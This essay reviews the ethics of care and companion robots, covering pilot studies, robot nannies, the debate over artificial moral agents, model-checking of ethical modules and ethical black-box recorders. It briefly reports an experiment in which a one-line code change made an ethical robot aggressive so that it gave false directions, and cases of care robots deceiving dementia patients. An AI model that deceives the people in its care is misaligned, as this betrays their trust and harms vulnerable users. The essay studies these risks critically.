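In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which eleven older adults and nine family care partners met Sava, a Pepper robot trained for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all of those interviewed thought such robots could be valuable companions for lonely older people. They cared most about compatibility and the quality of the interaction. Many also worried that the robot would talk down to people or treat them like children.

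The full results were awaiting publication when the team wrote this short account, which doesn't state whether the 11 older adults had the impairment themselves. People who find a robot valuable "for older people" after a pilot may also be less happy to have it in their own kitchen six months later.

Patronising language is one of the few relationship problems that software could largely fix. An observer can check for baby talk and excessive praise, and the user can correct it when it gets the tone wrong.

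Respess and colleagues want to guide the robot with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which weighs a person's character, the act itself and its likely results. Under this model, a lie could count against the deed even if it made the patient feel better. They recognise that a robot with Sava's expressive body could mislead people by displaying human traits. Scoring each action would catch this only if the designers treated a sympathetic gesture as a kind of statement.

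### Who still visits

The Sparrows' second objection, that robots will reduce human contact, doesn't depend on deception. They expect care homes to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intend, because staff made up 75–80% of the operating costs of high-care homes in Australia. Some of the lost contact would be easy to overlook, such as conversation with a cleaner, who may be one of the only people a resident with few visitors talks to.

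The effect depends on what the home does with the time it saves. Suppose a home has 60 residents and 180 staff hours a day, or three hours per resident, and robots take over a fifth of the work. If the home keeps all its staff, each resident could get 36 more minutes of human company a day. If it cuts staff hours by a fifth, each resident gets 36 fewer minutes of staff time. The robot and its ethical module could be identical in both cases, so the architecture does not affect whether residents lose human care, although a staffing rule or a contract could.

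Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield share this worry. *Granny and the robots* lists it among six concerns, along with loss of control, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception, and the question of when older people should be allowed to control robots. The paper also cites evidence that isolation harms health. In one study of 823 older people in Chicago, the lonelier participants were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease over five years. This doesn't prove that loneliness caused the disease, because people in its early stages may withdraw from others, but one can object to leaving residents alone without that proof.

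One reply is that human care is often absent or bad. *Granny and the robots* quotes a woman who found her husband close to tears in hospital because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, since the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair he could summon to take him to the toilet would have spared him the wait. Leineweber and colleagues cite a similar argument about the pandemic, when many older people would have had no company without a robot.

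This reply is strong in an emergency but weaker as a basis for policy. The Sparrows argue that researchers shouldn't ask older people to choose between a robot and nobody, because society could also pay for more human care. They propose a deliberative poll instead, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length, compare robots with realistic alternatives, and then vote. They expect this group would reject most of the proposed uses. The ACCOMPANY focus groups discussed how a robot should behave once it was in the home, rather than whether to use one. Bradwell, Jones and colleagues point out that little research has measured how common the philosophers' concerns are among the people affected.

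A robot can also bring people together. Respess and colleagues want their robot to connect users with friends, family and support groups. An ethical module could have the robot suggest a phone call, instead of another game, when its user has spoken to nobody else for two days. The school robot RESET shows that designers can aim for short interactions, although a company that measures success by daily use has a reason to aim for longer ones.

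Another way to preserve contact is to add the robot to an activity that people already share. *What helps, what hinders* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot developed for group therapy with six to eight people with dementia in a care home. A focus group that included a resident, therapists, nurses and an ethicist met four times over two years and named deception as an ethical barrier. The robot had eyes to give people somewhere to look, but its body wasn't designed to show emotion. Residents still spent the sessions with the therapist and each other. However, the focus group included only one person with dementia, and no relatives could attend.

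Leineweber and colleagues find it odd to claim that social robots give staff more time to talk to residents, since talking to residents is what these robots are for. Many of the publications they reviewed illustrate the time saved with jobs such as disinfecting door handles or carrying things, which a machine without a personality could do just as well. A home that wants to give its nurses more time for conversation could use a delivery cart, which raises fewer ethical questions than a companion robot.

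### Control and recognition

The Sparrows also argue that a resident who tells the cleaner where to put a vase has a small say in her own life and has her wish taken seriously by another person. A robot could put the vase in the same place, but they doubt that the resident would experience this as exercising autonomy, because nobody has recognised that her wish matters.

The hospital story suggests the opposite. Having to ask a person for help can also be humiliating, and some people may prefer a machine for intimate tasks. So whether a robot gives someone more control probably depends on the task and on who directs it. *Granny and the robots* warns that robots controlled by busy staff could make people feel like objects to be lifted and moved around.

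An architecture can address part of this by giving the user's instructions priority over a relative's convenience and refusing only dangerous instructions, such as the paper's example of an older person who asks a robot to throw them off a balcony. It can't supply recognition by another human being.

### Robot nannies and attachment in childhood

The main worry with young children is how a relationship with a robot affects their development. In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) consider robots that replace a child's main carers for part or all of the day. They raise questions about privacy, restraint, deception and accountability, but treat the child's emotional wellbeing as the most pressing issue.

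Their argument draws on research into attachment, the bond between a young child and the people who look after her. A child learns how to relate to others partly through this bond. If much of her early companionship comes from a machine, she may be poorly prepared to deal with people. Feeding and washing a child also help to form the bond. Parents may make things worse if they take the child's delight in the robot as a sign that it meets her emotional needs.

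There is little evidence on either side. Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, note a lack of long-term studies of how robots affect social and emotional development. Such studies have been difficult because most robots for children were expensive, fragile and made for no more than a few weeks or months of use, and ethics committees might object to large trials. An experiment that gave some infants a robot in place of a parent would be indefensible.

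The argument is strongest for infants and for robots that replace a parent for long periods. It doesn't show that a seven-year-old suffers from half an hour of reading practice with a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) themselves consider how age and mental faculties affect the balance between the rights of people in a robot's care.

A time limit in the software could reduce the risk by stopping the robot from minding a child for hours. But the software can't ensure that a parent takes over, and if the robot switches itself off while a toddler is alone with it, it creates a new danger.

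Being honest about what a robot is may also help less with children than with adults. In research that Constantinescu and colleagues cite, explaining that a robot was only a mechanism had little effect on whether children thought it had a mind. Children can see a robot as a possible friend and still be reluctant to give it rights, so they don't simply mistake it for a person. Some researchers think children place robots in a new category, neither alive nor not alive. That makes it difficult to say whether a child who loves a robot has a false belief about it.

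### Friendship and a child's character

Even a robot that never lies to a child and never replaces her parents might affect the kind of person she becomes. Human friends get bored, want a turn and sulk when she cheats, so she has to learn patience and fairness. She needs very little of either with an obedient robot. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the possible result moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice.

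Cruelty is a related worry, since most robots don't object to abuse and some children seem to enjoy abusing them. Robert Sparrow argues that kicking a robot dog shows a cruel character even though the dog feels nothing, but that kindness to it doesn't count as a virtue because nobody benefits.

Constantinescu and colleagues think this is too pessimistic for children. They start from Aristotle's distinction between friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure, and on each friend's good character. A robot has no character, so it can't be a friend in the last and fullest sense. But young children are only beginning to form such friendships, and they learn about friendship partly through play. A child who comforts a teddy bear or argues with an imaginary companion exercises affection and moral imagination, even though the bear and the companion can't benefit. A robot could play a similar role.

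The comparison with a teddy bear is weak in one respect, because a company decides what the robot says instead of leaving the child to make it up. Constantinescu and colleagues respond that the robot should be designed not to present itself as the equivalent of a human friend or return affection as if it were one. It should also challenge the child's reasoning, for example by letting her help build or program it. They also want parents, developers and marketers to bear responsibility when an interaction goes wrong.

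An ethical module could enforce several of these conditions. It could reject declarations of love, require turn-taking, and stop a game when a child hits the robot. This reduces the objection and might give the child some useful practice. But if the robot has taken the place of other children, these rules won't restore the child's contact with them.

### The end of Moxie

Moxie was a small talking robot that the American company Embodied sold as a companion for children. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round failed. Moxie needed the company's servers to hold conversations, so parents had to prepare their children to lose a companion that would soon stop talking to them, even though it looked undamaged.

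No onboard module could have prevented this harm, which happened because a company ran out of money. A better module might even have increased the harm, since people become attached more easily to a kind and reliable robot. Leineweber and colleagues list the withdrawal of beneficial robots among the hazards for care recipients, and mention that care facilities have to cope when a manufacturer stops supporting its technology.

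The measures that could help are outside the ethical module. Van Maris and colleagues thought it unethical to study attachment and then simply remove the robot, so they planned the ending of their study from the start. They gave participants a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the experimenter's contact details in case they wanted to see the robot again. A company could make similar plans and set aside money to keep its servers running for a few months, so that families can end the friendship gradually.

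A manufacturer could also build robots that work without its servers. Respess and colleagues want the language model to run offline on local hardware, mainly to protect private data, but this would also let a robot keep working after its manufacturer shuts down. Embodied later released software that let owners run Moxie from a computer at home. This helped families with the technical skill to set it up, but it would have helped more families if the robot had worked that way when they bought it.

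## Whether care robots should make ethical decisions

Van Maris and colleagues made an ethical choice themselves, rather than leaving it to the robot, when they planned a gentle ending for their study with Pepper. Some ethicists think people should make all of a care robot's ethical choices this way. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the fullest case for this view in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine the reasons researchers had given for building artificial moral agents, reject every one, and call for a moratorium on selling robots said to reason ethically.

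Two papers defend the field. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight researchers, including the Andersons and Winfield, answer separately and often contradict one another. In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Formosa and the computer scientist Ryan support using robots that make ethical decisions for some jobs but not others.

Much of the debate relies on a scale by the philosopher James Moor:

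- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose use has ethical effects, such as a kettle that can burn someone.
- An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it to, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent reasons with ethical considerations itself, as the Andersons' medication robot does.
- A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, also has consciousness, intentions and free will.

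Nobody here objects to implicit ethical agents or claims to have built a full one. The dispute is about explicit ethical agents.

### Robots are coming anyway

Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach call artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable", because robots are moving into places where their actions matter morally. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, takes it as self-evident that autonomous robots will sometimes make inadequate decisions. He adds that any everyday decision can become a moral one if acting or not acting might hurt someone.

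Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots will work in places where ethical questions arise, but not that the robots will have to reason morally. Trainers make therapy dogs safe to work in nursing homes without expecting them to think about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, is used in life-and-death situations, but the human operator decides what to do. They argue that the potential to cause harm is not enough to make moral reasoning necessary, because then even a fridge that could leak its owner's data would need it.

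Fabio Fossa, one of the eight respondents, suggests asking whether a human who did the whole job would have to use moral judgement. If so, fully automating the job hands that judgement to the machine too. Corti only advises, so the operator still makes the moral judgements. A robot that decides whether to report a missed tablet takes over moral judgement from a human, while one that carries laundry takes over hardly any.

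The test doesn't show that anyone has to automate the job. Winfield agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents aren't inevitable. Adam Poulsen argues that healthcare will need them because there are too few carers. But the Sparrows' point about paying for more human care also applies to his argument.

### Preventing harm

Scheutz also claims that only morally competent robots can minimize harm to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawnmower guards and lift door sensors prevent injuries without any need for ethics. They say engineers should call a robot designed to prevent injuries safe rather than moral, because calling it moral invites users to believe that it cares about them.

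Formosa and Ryan describe three situations in which safety features are not enough. A robot may need to act to prevent harm, for example when someone falls into a river. It may have to put one person's safety before another's, as a triage robot would if there wasn't enough medicine for everyone. Or safety may conflict with another value, as when a competent patient refuses treatment. They add that the robot should decide only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, unnecessary, or inappropriate.

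That condition rules out many cases in a staffed care home, where a nurse can usually come within minutes, but far fewer in a private home at night. The argument for an ethical module is therefore strongest when nobody is around, but then nobody can correct the module's mistakes either.

Fossa imagines a very weak but clear-minded patient who decides to stop eating, while her robot keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot would pass a physical safety check. The critics could answer that a well-designed feeding robot stops when the patient refuses, and that designers can build this in without giving the robot any moral reasoning. This is a good answer, but such a robot protects the patient's autonomy as well as her body, so "safe" is too narrow a word for the robot the critics should want.

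Poulsen would combine safe design with ethical decisions and always put safety first. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair lets an impatient user steer, then takes back control if she is about to hit something. Putting safety first works well for preventing a collision, because the danger is immediate and the override is short. But taken literally, the same priority would make the robot keep feeding Fossa's patient.

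### Cases nobody foresaw

Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit argue that as systems become more sophisticated, they will need their own "ethical subroutines" because engineers can't predict every situation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where the machine works. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can't predict its next move, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later called a similar idea envelopment. A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid robot at a sink might.

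Formosa and Ryan object that nobody can put barricades around a care robot. But a designer can still restrict the robot's tasks. If a reminder robot has only six possible actions, any unexpected behavior will be one of those six. The objection is stronger for robots that use language models, since they can say almost anything.

It's also doubtful that an ethical module copes much better with surprises. The Andersons say their learned principle can guide a robot even in unanticipated situations, but someone or something first has to describe the situation in terms of the right duties. Winfield rejects this justification too, arguing that every robot is somewhat unpredictable around people and that ethical robots would need tougher testing than others before anyone certified them.

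### Earning public trust

Another researcher, Vincent Wiegel, expects moral robots to increase our confidence in machines that act on our behalf. The critics ask whether people would be trusting the algorithm, its designer or the development process. Trusting the algorithm would require openness about how the software works, trusting the designer would require a code of conduct, and trusting the process would require standards and certificates. None of these measures requires a robot that reasons morally. The critics also find it inconsistent to promote such robots as both unpredictable and trustworthy, though Erica Neely, another respondent, points out that we trust people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent.

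There is little evidence either way. Poulsen reports that in a study with 102 participants, a care robot that adapted to its user's values proved acceptable and usable. This does not show that people would still trust such a robot after living with it for months. Winfield says field trials are needed to find out, and he doubts that trust would depend on a robot's ethical behaviour. He thinks a resident should be able to ask "what would you do if I fell down?" and get a plain answer. If the robot then behaves as she expects, she may come to trust it.

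An ethical module could even reduce trust. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite a film, *Robot & Frank* (2012), rather than a researcher for the claim that moral reasoning would stop people from misusing robots. In the film, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. For example, if an elderly person at home asks for a fourth glass of wine, it is unclear whether a robot that brings it is helping to damage her health or just doing its job.

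The defenders give different answers:

| Respondent | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Poulsen | put wellbeing before pleasure, so presumably refuse |
| The Andersons | refuse and contact her doctor, if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking |
| Neely | probably refuse if she accepted it to look after her health, but bring the wine if its job is only to fetch things |
| Formosa and Ryan | usually bring it, as a relative would |

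These answers support the critics, because a manufacturer couldn't follow all of them. But leaving out the ethical module doesn't avoid the problem, since a manufacturer that builds a robot to fetch whatever people ask for has decided that it should bring the wine. Neely's answer is the most practical because it relies on prior consent, as Hooker and Kim's did for reporting refusals. Neely adds that even a health robot might bring the wine in palliative care, where comfort matters more than long-term health.

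A module can also create new opportunities for misuse. Winfield reports that he and Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes the experiment, in which a second robot played a person choosing between two shells. The ethical version warned the "person" when it headed for the wrong shell. The competitive version got to the right shell first and blocked the way, and the aggressive version gave false directions.

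### Machines as more consistent judges

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few humans live as moral saints "but a robot could". The philosopher Eric Dietrich thinks that evolution has made people immoral and that machines would be a vast improvement. A robot wouldn't get tired or favour its friends, and it would make the same decision each time.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins dispute the claim that machines could make better moral decisions than people. They argue that it assumes a known standard of moral truth, that good judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a car crash. A human driver has time only to react by instinct, while a self-driving car could take moral considerations into account, which they consider an improvement whichever theory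 of moral truth is right. The example doesn't apply well to care, where few decisions have to be made in a split second.

Consistency is a more relevant advantage, because a robot won't snap at a resident when a tired carer might. But its mistakes will be consistent too. A bad default setting can affect more people than one carer's poor judgement, because it reaches everyone who has that model of robot.

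The defenders disagree about how serious the loss of moral skill would be. Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates's warning that writing would weaken people's memory, and Neely notes that owning a calculator doesn't stop her from doing arithmetic. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously in care work, which exercises important moral skills and involves vulnerable people.

Gips also hoped that people would learn about ethics by trying to program it. GenEth exposes contradictions in ethicists' verdicts, which suggests he was right. This is a reason to build such systems in a laboratory, but it doesn't justify putting one in a resident's bedroom.

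### Settling the ethics during design

The main alternative is care-centred value-sensitive design, which van Wynsberghe proposed in *Designing Robots for Care* (2012), several years before the critique. In value-sensitive design, designers identify the values a technology affects and try to support them. Van Wynsberghe's version takes its values from care, and Coghlan, Lederman and Waycott trace it to the work of the care ethicist Joan Tronto.

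Tronto's framework has four moral elements. Attentiveness means noticing a need, responsibility means taking it on, and competence means meeting it well. Reciprocity concerns how the person responds to the care and how the carer takes that response into account. The slides for a talk, *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, set out the method in three steps:

1. Describe the current practice, with its particular setting and people, and how the four elements appear in it.
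2. Describe the robot and what it can do.
3. Describe the practice again with the robot included, and see how the four elements have changed.

A nurse who lifts a patient out of bed by hand can feel the patient tense up and stop. If a robot does the lifting alone, the design team has to ask how that tension will be detected. If the nurse instead wears a motorised suit that takes some of the strain, she still has her hands on the patient. The robot and the suit might both pass the same safety test despite this difference.

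Designers can use the method to evaluate an existing robot. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* describes how to use it step by step while developing a new one. If a robot is used outside healthcare, van Wynsberghe requires designers to show first that it is part of a care practice.

Turning it into engineering is difficult. In the Delft thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) still finds a significant disconnect between the technical logic of efficiency and what caring relationships require. The result also depends on who describes the practice, because a manager and a resident may have very different ideas about what makes a good evening.

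### A resident who cries after a phone call

Suppose a robot in a nursing home notices that a resident cries every evening after a phone call from her son.

A duty-weighing module would compare the robot's options, such as saying nothing, asking her how she is, or telling a nurse. On the first evening, a gentle question might score best. After a week, the possible benefit of telling a nurse might outweigh the loss of privacy. The module can therefore respond to a pattern even if the robot's designers never thought about phone calls.

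A care robot needs to know how serious a woman's crying is, but it can't learn this from a microphone. She may miss her son, they may be grieving together for his father, or he may be pressing her for money. Crying might do her good in the first two cases, but in the third she needs help soon.

In care-centred design, the team observes how people give care before introducing a robot. During several evenings in a care home, for example, the team might find that an assistant who brings tea at eight sees that a resident has been crying and sits with her for five minutes. The assistant knows the family and can tell whether the resident wants to talk. If a robot took over the tea round, the resident would lose this attention, however accurately the robot detected crying. The team might therefore have the robot carry laundry and leave the tea to the assistant.

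If the home has too few staff for that, the robot could ask the resident whether she wants someone to come, and page the assistant if she says yes. When she moves in, she could decide who may hear about her moods.

The design approach handles this case better, mainly because the best response depends on whether someone who knows the resident is free to come, and no module controls that. But it doesn't cover every case. One evening the resident may say "don't tell anyone" and sound frightened, and the robot will have to either act or do nothing. The team could have it page the nurse without giving details, but then they have written an ethical rule for the robot to apply. Good design can settle most of the ethics in advance and leave the robot a small number of decisions, which the team should test most carefully.

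### Judgement without understanding or feeling

Amanda Sharkey doubts that a robot could handle even those few decisions. She argues that moral competence matters in situations with no single correct answer, where a good choice depends on understanding the people involved. Current robots lack that understanding, and she doubts that a machine without a living body could acquire it. She draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals bond with their young and feel distress when the young are in danger. On this view, concern for others grows out of concern for oneself, so a robot that can't suffer or care about itself can't care about others.

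Sharkey considers a counterargument from the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that moral judgement doesn't require empathy. But Prinz thinks it does require emotions of some kind, such as anger or guilt, so his view does little to support the idea that robots can make moral judgements. Sharkey concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that need moral understanding, including the care of children and older people. She sees no need to build a robot nanny just to show that it harms children.

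The Andersons reply that feelings often lead people to behave badly. They think a robot must recognise people's emotions and respond to them properly, but doesn't need emotions of its own. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, agree with Sharkey that robots that look after people must have moral competence, but conclude that researchers should try to build it. They divide moral competence into abilities such as knowing norms, making moral decisions and communicating about them. Sharkey finds a related account by Malle useful as an analysis, but says no artificial system comes close to meeting it.

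The objection combines two claims that need different answers. A robot may be able to work out that it should fetch the assistant without feeling sad, but if the resident wants someone to be sad with her, even a correct decision will not give her that.

The claim about understanding is harder to judge, and part of Sharkey's evidence is old. In 2017, she could cite a lack of robust language understanding as a basic obstacle. Language models can now suggest several plausible reasons why a resident might cry after a phone call, but they often lack information about that particular resident. A new carer would lack it too, but she could ask, watch the resident's face and talk to colleagues. A robot can do some of this, so the gap depends partly on what information it has and partly on how well it uses that information. Researchers could measure both by comparing the robot's interpretations of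 real situations with those of staff who know the residents, before allowing the robot to act on its interpretations.

### Who answers for a bad decision

Suppose the robot tells the resident's son that she cries after his calls, and he turns out to be the one pressing her for money. The manufacturer made alerting relatives the default, the home listed the son as her contact without asking her, and a therapist approved the robot for her room. The manufacturer, the home and the therapist can each blame the others, or say that the robot decided.

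Sharkey thinks that calling a machine ethical makes this excuse easier. She follows Deborah Johnson, who compares such systems to a landmine. Even if a landmine assessed its surroundings before exploding, people would have developed its rules and chosen where to put it. Formosa and Ryan cite evidence that people treat robots as responsible even when the robots clearly aren't, which can draw blame away from owners and developers.

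They see the remaining gap in responsibility as a practical problem that regulation can solve. Dog owners can be responsible for what their dogs do without fully controlling them, and a compulsory tax or insurance scheme could cover harm from self-driving cars. Insurance would suit physical injuries such as a broken hip, but it would do little for damage to a relationship, such as when a resident's son stops calling.

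The Andersons want the blame to go to the people who design and build the machine. That is clear, but incomplete for care robots, because homes and therapists change the settings after delivery. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed:

- the manufacturer, for how the module weighs things, for its default settings, and for telling buyers what it can't detect
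- the home, for staffing, contact lists and the jobs it gives the robot
- the therapist, for the settings she chose and the actions she had a realistic chance to stop

The words "realistic chance" matter in a system like DREAM's, which treats a therapist's silence as agreement.

How an ethical module works also affects whether it makes responsibility harder to trace. A module that follows a readable rule naming the person who approved it may make responsibility easier to trace than it is in an ordinary robot, but if the module has learned from the corrections of therapists in ten clinics, it may be impossible to say whose judgement it applied.

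### Which disagreements are about words

Fossa suggests thinking of these robots as tools that carry out tasks within moral limits chosen by people, and believes that most of the critique then no longer applies. Sharkey would describe the Andersons' work as being about patient reminders. Both proposals change only the description, so the Andersons' robot would run the same code and report the same missed tablets.

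Calling a robot "moral" could affect how people behave. A resident who hears the robot described this way may expect it to care about her, and a manager may supervise it less. Researchers could test this by describing the same robot differently to two groups.

Other disagreements would affect how robots are designed or used. Under the Andersons' rule that machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree, a robot would stop and ask for help. Formosa and Ryan reply, much as Hooker and Kim did, that a robot may be unable to avoid choosing, so it would need to be able to decide. Sharkey's view would mean fewer robots in care roles, regardless of their software.

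Keith Miller, Marty Wolf and Frances Grodzinsky say that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it can reconsider them afterwards and reprogram itself to do better. A designer who accepted this definition would have to give the robot a memory of its decisions and their results, which Winfield's robots lacked. The robot would also be harder to certify, since its behaviour could change after the tests.

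The proposed moratorium, as worded, covers robots that *claim* to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield answered in 2019 that it was premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. Its wording is also a weakness, because a company could avoid the moratorium by selling the same robot without calling it ethical. A restriction on what a robot may do without a person's approval, such as reporting a resident to her family or refusing her request, would be much harder to avoid.

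## Verification, records and legal duties

A restriction on what a robot may do without approval protects people only if someone can check that the robot follows it. Engineers can do some of this checking before the robot goes on sale, by proving that its ethical module follows its rules. After an accident, investigators need a record of what the module decided and why.

### Proving that a module follows its rules

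Ordinary tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every state a piece of software can reach. If the property fails, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used one on the Bristol consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and scores the results. They rewrote its decision part as a small logical program that puts humans before robots and a fall into the hole before a collision. Then they replaced the simulator with a test environment that offered four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: the human or the robot falls into the hole, or the human or the robot has a collision. That gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations per action, and for four actions

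$$16^4 = 65{,}536$$

The checker covered them all. The engine picked an action that would put the human in the hole only when every other action would have done so too.

Bremner and colleagues went further and verified the decision module of a working Nao robot. It ranked tasks by Asimov's laws, the fictional rules under which a robot protects humans first, obeys them second and protects itself third. They chose these laws as a familiar test case and didn't recommend them. The method has four steps:

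1. Programmers write the module as rules that act on beliefs, such as "the human is close to danger".
2. A translator turns the rules into a model that the checker can run.
3. A test environment supplies every combination of beliefs and of comparisons between tasks. On human safety, for example, the first task can be better, the second can be better, or they can tie.
4. The checker tests each property in every state that results.

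One of the properties concerns disobedience. With $t_1$ and $t_2$ for two tasks, it is

$$\Box\big[\,\big(B(\text{current}(t_1)) \wedge P(t_2 \prec_{ro} t_1)\big) \rightarrow P(t_1 \prec_{hd} t_2)\,\big]$$

The box means "it is always the case that", $B$ means that the module holds a belief, and $P$ means that the program has calculated something. $t_2 \prec_{ro} t_1$ means that task $t_2$ is better than task $t_1$ at getting the robot where the person ordered it to go, and $t_1 \prec_{hd} t_2$ means that $t_1$ is better than $t_2$ at keeping the person away from danger. The whole formula means that the robot may pick the less obedient task only if that task is safer for the person.

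With two tasks, the proof took 48 seconds and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, the model grew so large that the team gave up after a week. They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is also safer than C. This left 1,708,076 states, and the proof took about three days.

Without that assumption, the checker had quickly found cases where the module selected no task because its pairwise comparisons of the three tasks formed a cycle. Comparisons of distance can't form a cycle, and Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that their comparisons are consistent. Ethical comparisons can form one, for example when a panel of carers votes on pairs of options and majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A robot that used those votes would have no best option.

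Exhaustive checking would also work for the Andersons' medication principle. With whole-number scores, two actions can differ by −2 to 2 on harm, −4 to 4 on benefit and −2 to 2 on autonomy, giving $5 \times 9 \times 5 = 225$ possible differences. In 111 of them, including the one where the actions score the same, each action is preferable to the other under the principle, so it gives no decision. Many of these cases may never arise with a real patient, but a clinic would want a list of them before using the robot.

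### What the proof leaves out

These properties are about the module's beliefs, which can be wrong. If the tracking system wrongly reports that a person is standing still, the module can apply its rules correctly and still fail to prevent her fall. Bremner and colleagues accept that they can show only that a robot acts for the right reasons, not that it always does the right thing. That assurance is less useful for a robot that reads faces, because its beliefs may often be wrong. DREAM's software misread more than a third of facial expressions, and a proof about the decision rules would not have corrected those errors.

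The proof also does not cover numerical thresholds. In most of the Nao trials, the module treated two tasks as equally safe if both kept the person at least 1.5 metres from danger. The test environment replaces the calculations that use this threshold, so every property would still pass if the distance were reduced to one centimetre.

A smaller gap is that the proof covers at most three tasks, while the robot compared five when the stand-in for the human was in danger. Bremner and colleagues consider three enough because their planner adds three. The result probably extends to five, since the module compares tasks in pairs, but they didn't prove it.

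Model checking can establish whether a robot's software follows its rules, but not whether the rules are good. If someone made the robot aggressive by altering a line of code, checking the altered version against the original properties could catch the change. But a manufacturer could write a property that puts sales before the user's welfare and prove that its robot satisfies it. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) reviews model checking alongside the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, which establishes whether ethicists approve of the software's answers. A care home needs both methods, and probably the residents' opinion as well.

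Results about the robot's surroundings depend heavily on how those surroundings are modelled. Dennis and colleagues also placed their engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two humans. One human never fell in, and the other fell in with a probability of about 72%. In the physical trials, the robot had rescued both stand-ins for humans in only 9% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their crude grid, where the robot could cross the arena in one move.

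The method is more useful for some care robot designs than for others. The Parkinson's mediator works from twelve true-or-false assertions, so its rules have to handle only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations at any moment, not counting its record of earlier interventions. A checker could easily cover them all. In a design that uses a language model, a checker could verify that the observer never releases a reply that failed its tests, but it couldn't verify the tests themselves if they rely on a neural network to judge whether a sentence is empathetic.

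A sensible compromise is to keep checking the robot while it is in use. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that builds a monitor from the assumptions used in the proof. If an assumption fails during use, the monitor detects that the robot is in an unverified state, and a care robot could then call a nurse.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can reconstruct a crash. In 2017, Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an equivalent for robots, the ethical black box, because they consider it irresponsible to use social robots without one. In UWE's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, they call for a law requiring one in every robot. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should record the ethical governor's internal states, so that an investigator can find out exactly why the robot chose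 wrongly.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft standard for robot data recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own recorder to answer "why did you just do that?" Each record has a date and time, and can include motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

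The draft has weaknesses for investigating ethical modules. It requires records of the robot's operation to include only times, the record's size and a checksum. All other fields are optional, including the robot's decisions. Optional fields make sense for sensors, which vary between robots, but every robot with an ethical module makes decisions. The checksum detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, which matters if the manufacturer has access to the robot before investigators do.

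The other weakness is that the recorder covers too short a period. A recorder that holds $n$ records and writes $r$ of them per second covers only the last $n/r$ seconds. The draft's example has 400 records, so at one per second it would cover less than seven minutes. That is enough to investigate a fall, but a user's dependence on a robot grows over months and would not show up in so short a record. A daily total of the hours she spent talking to the robot would be much more useful and would need very little memory.

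### Three staged investigations

Jirotka and Winfield tested the recorder in RoboTIPS, a British research project that staged robot accidents and had outsiders investigate them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) sets out the project's framework, which uses why-because analysis. Investigators list the events and ask, for each one, whether the accident would still have happened without it. The list includes things that should have happened but didn't. In the paper's fictional case, an older woman called Rose falls from a chair in her kitchen. She isn't wearing her alarm bracelet and is too weak to call out to her robot from more than two metres away.

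In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot in Bristol. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the logs and correctly worked out the robot's role in the accident.

The June 2023 case in Oxford was closer to the worries about attachment. In the scenario, a girl's attachment to her robot dog became addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus changed how the dog behaved. The team staged only the investigation, because simulating psychological harm to a child would have been unethical. The log helped the investigators trace the dog's behaviour to the virus. This is weak evidence that the recorder can explain harm to a relationship, because a virus is much easier to find in a log than the other causes of a child's dependence.

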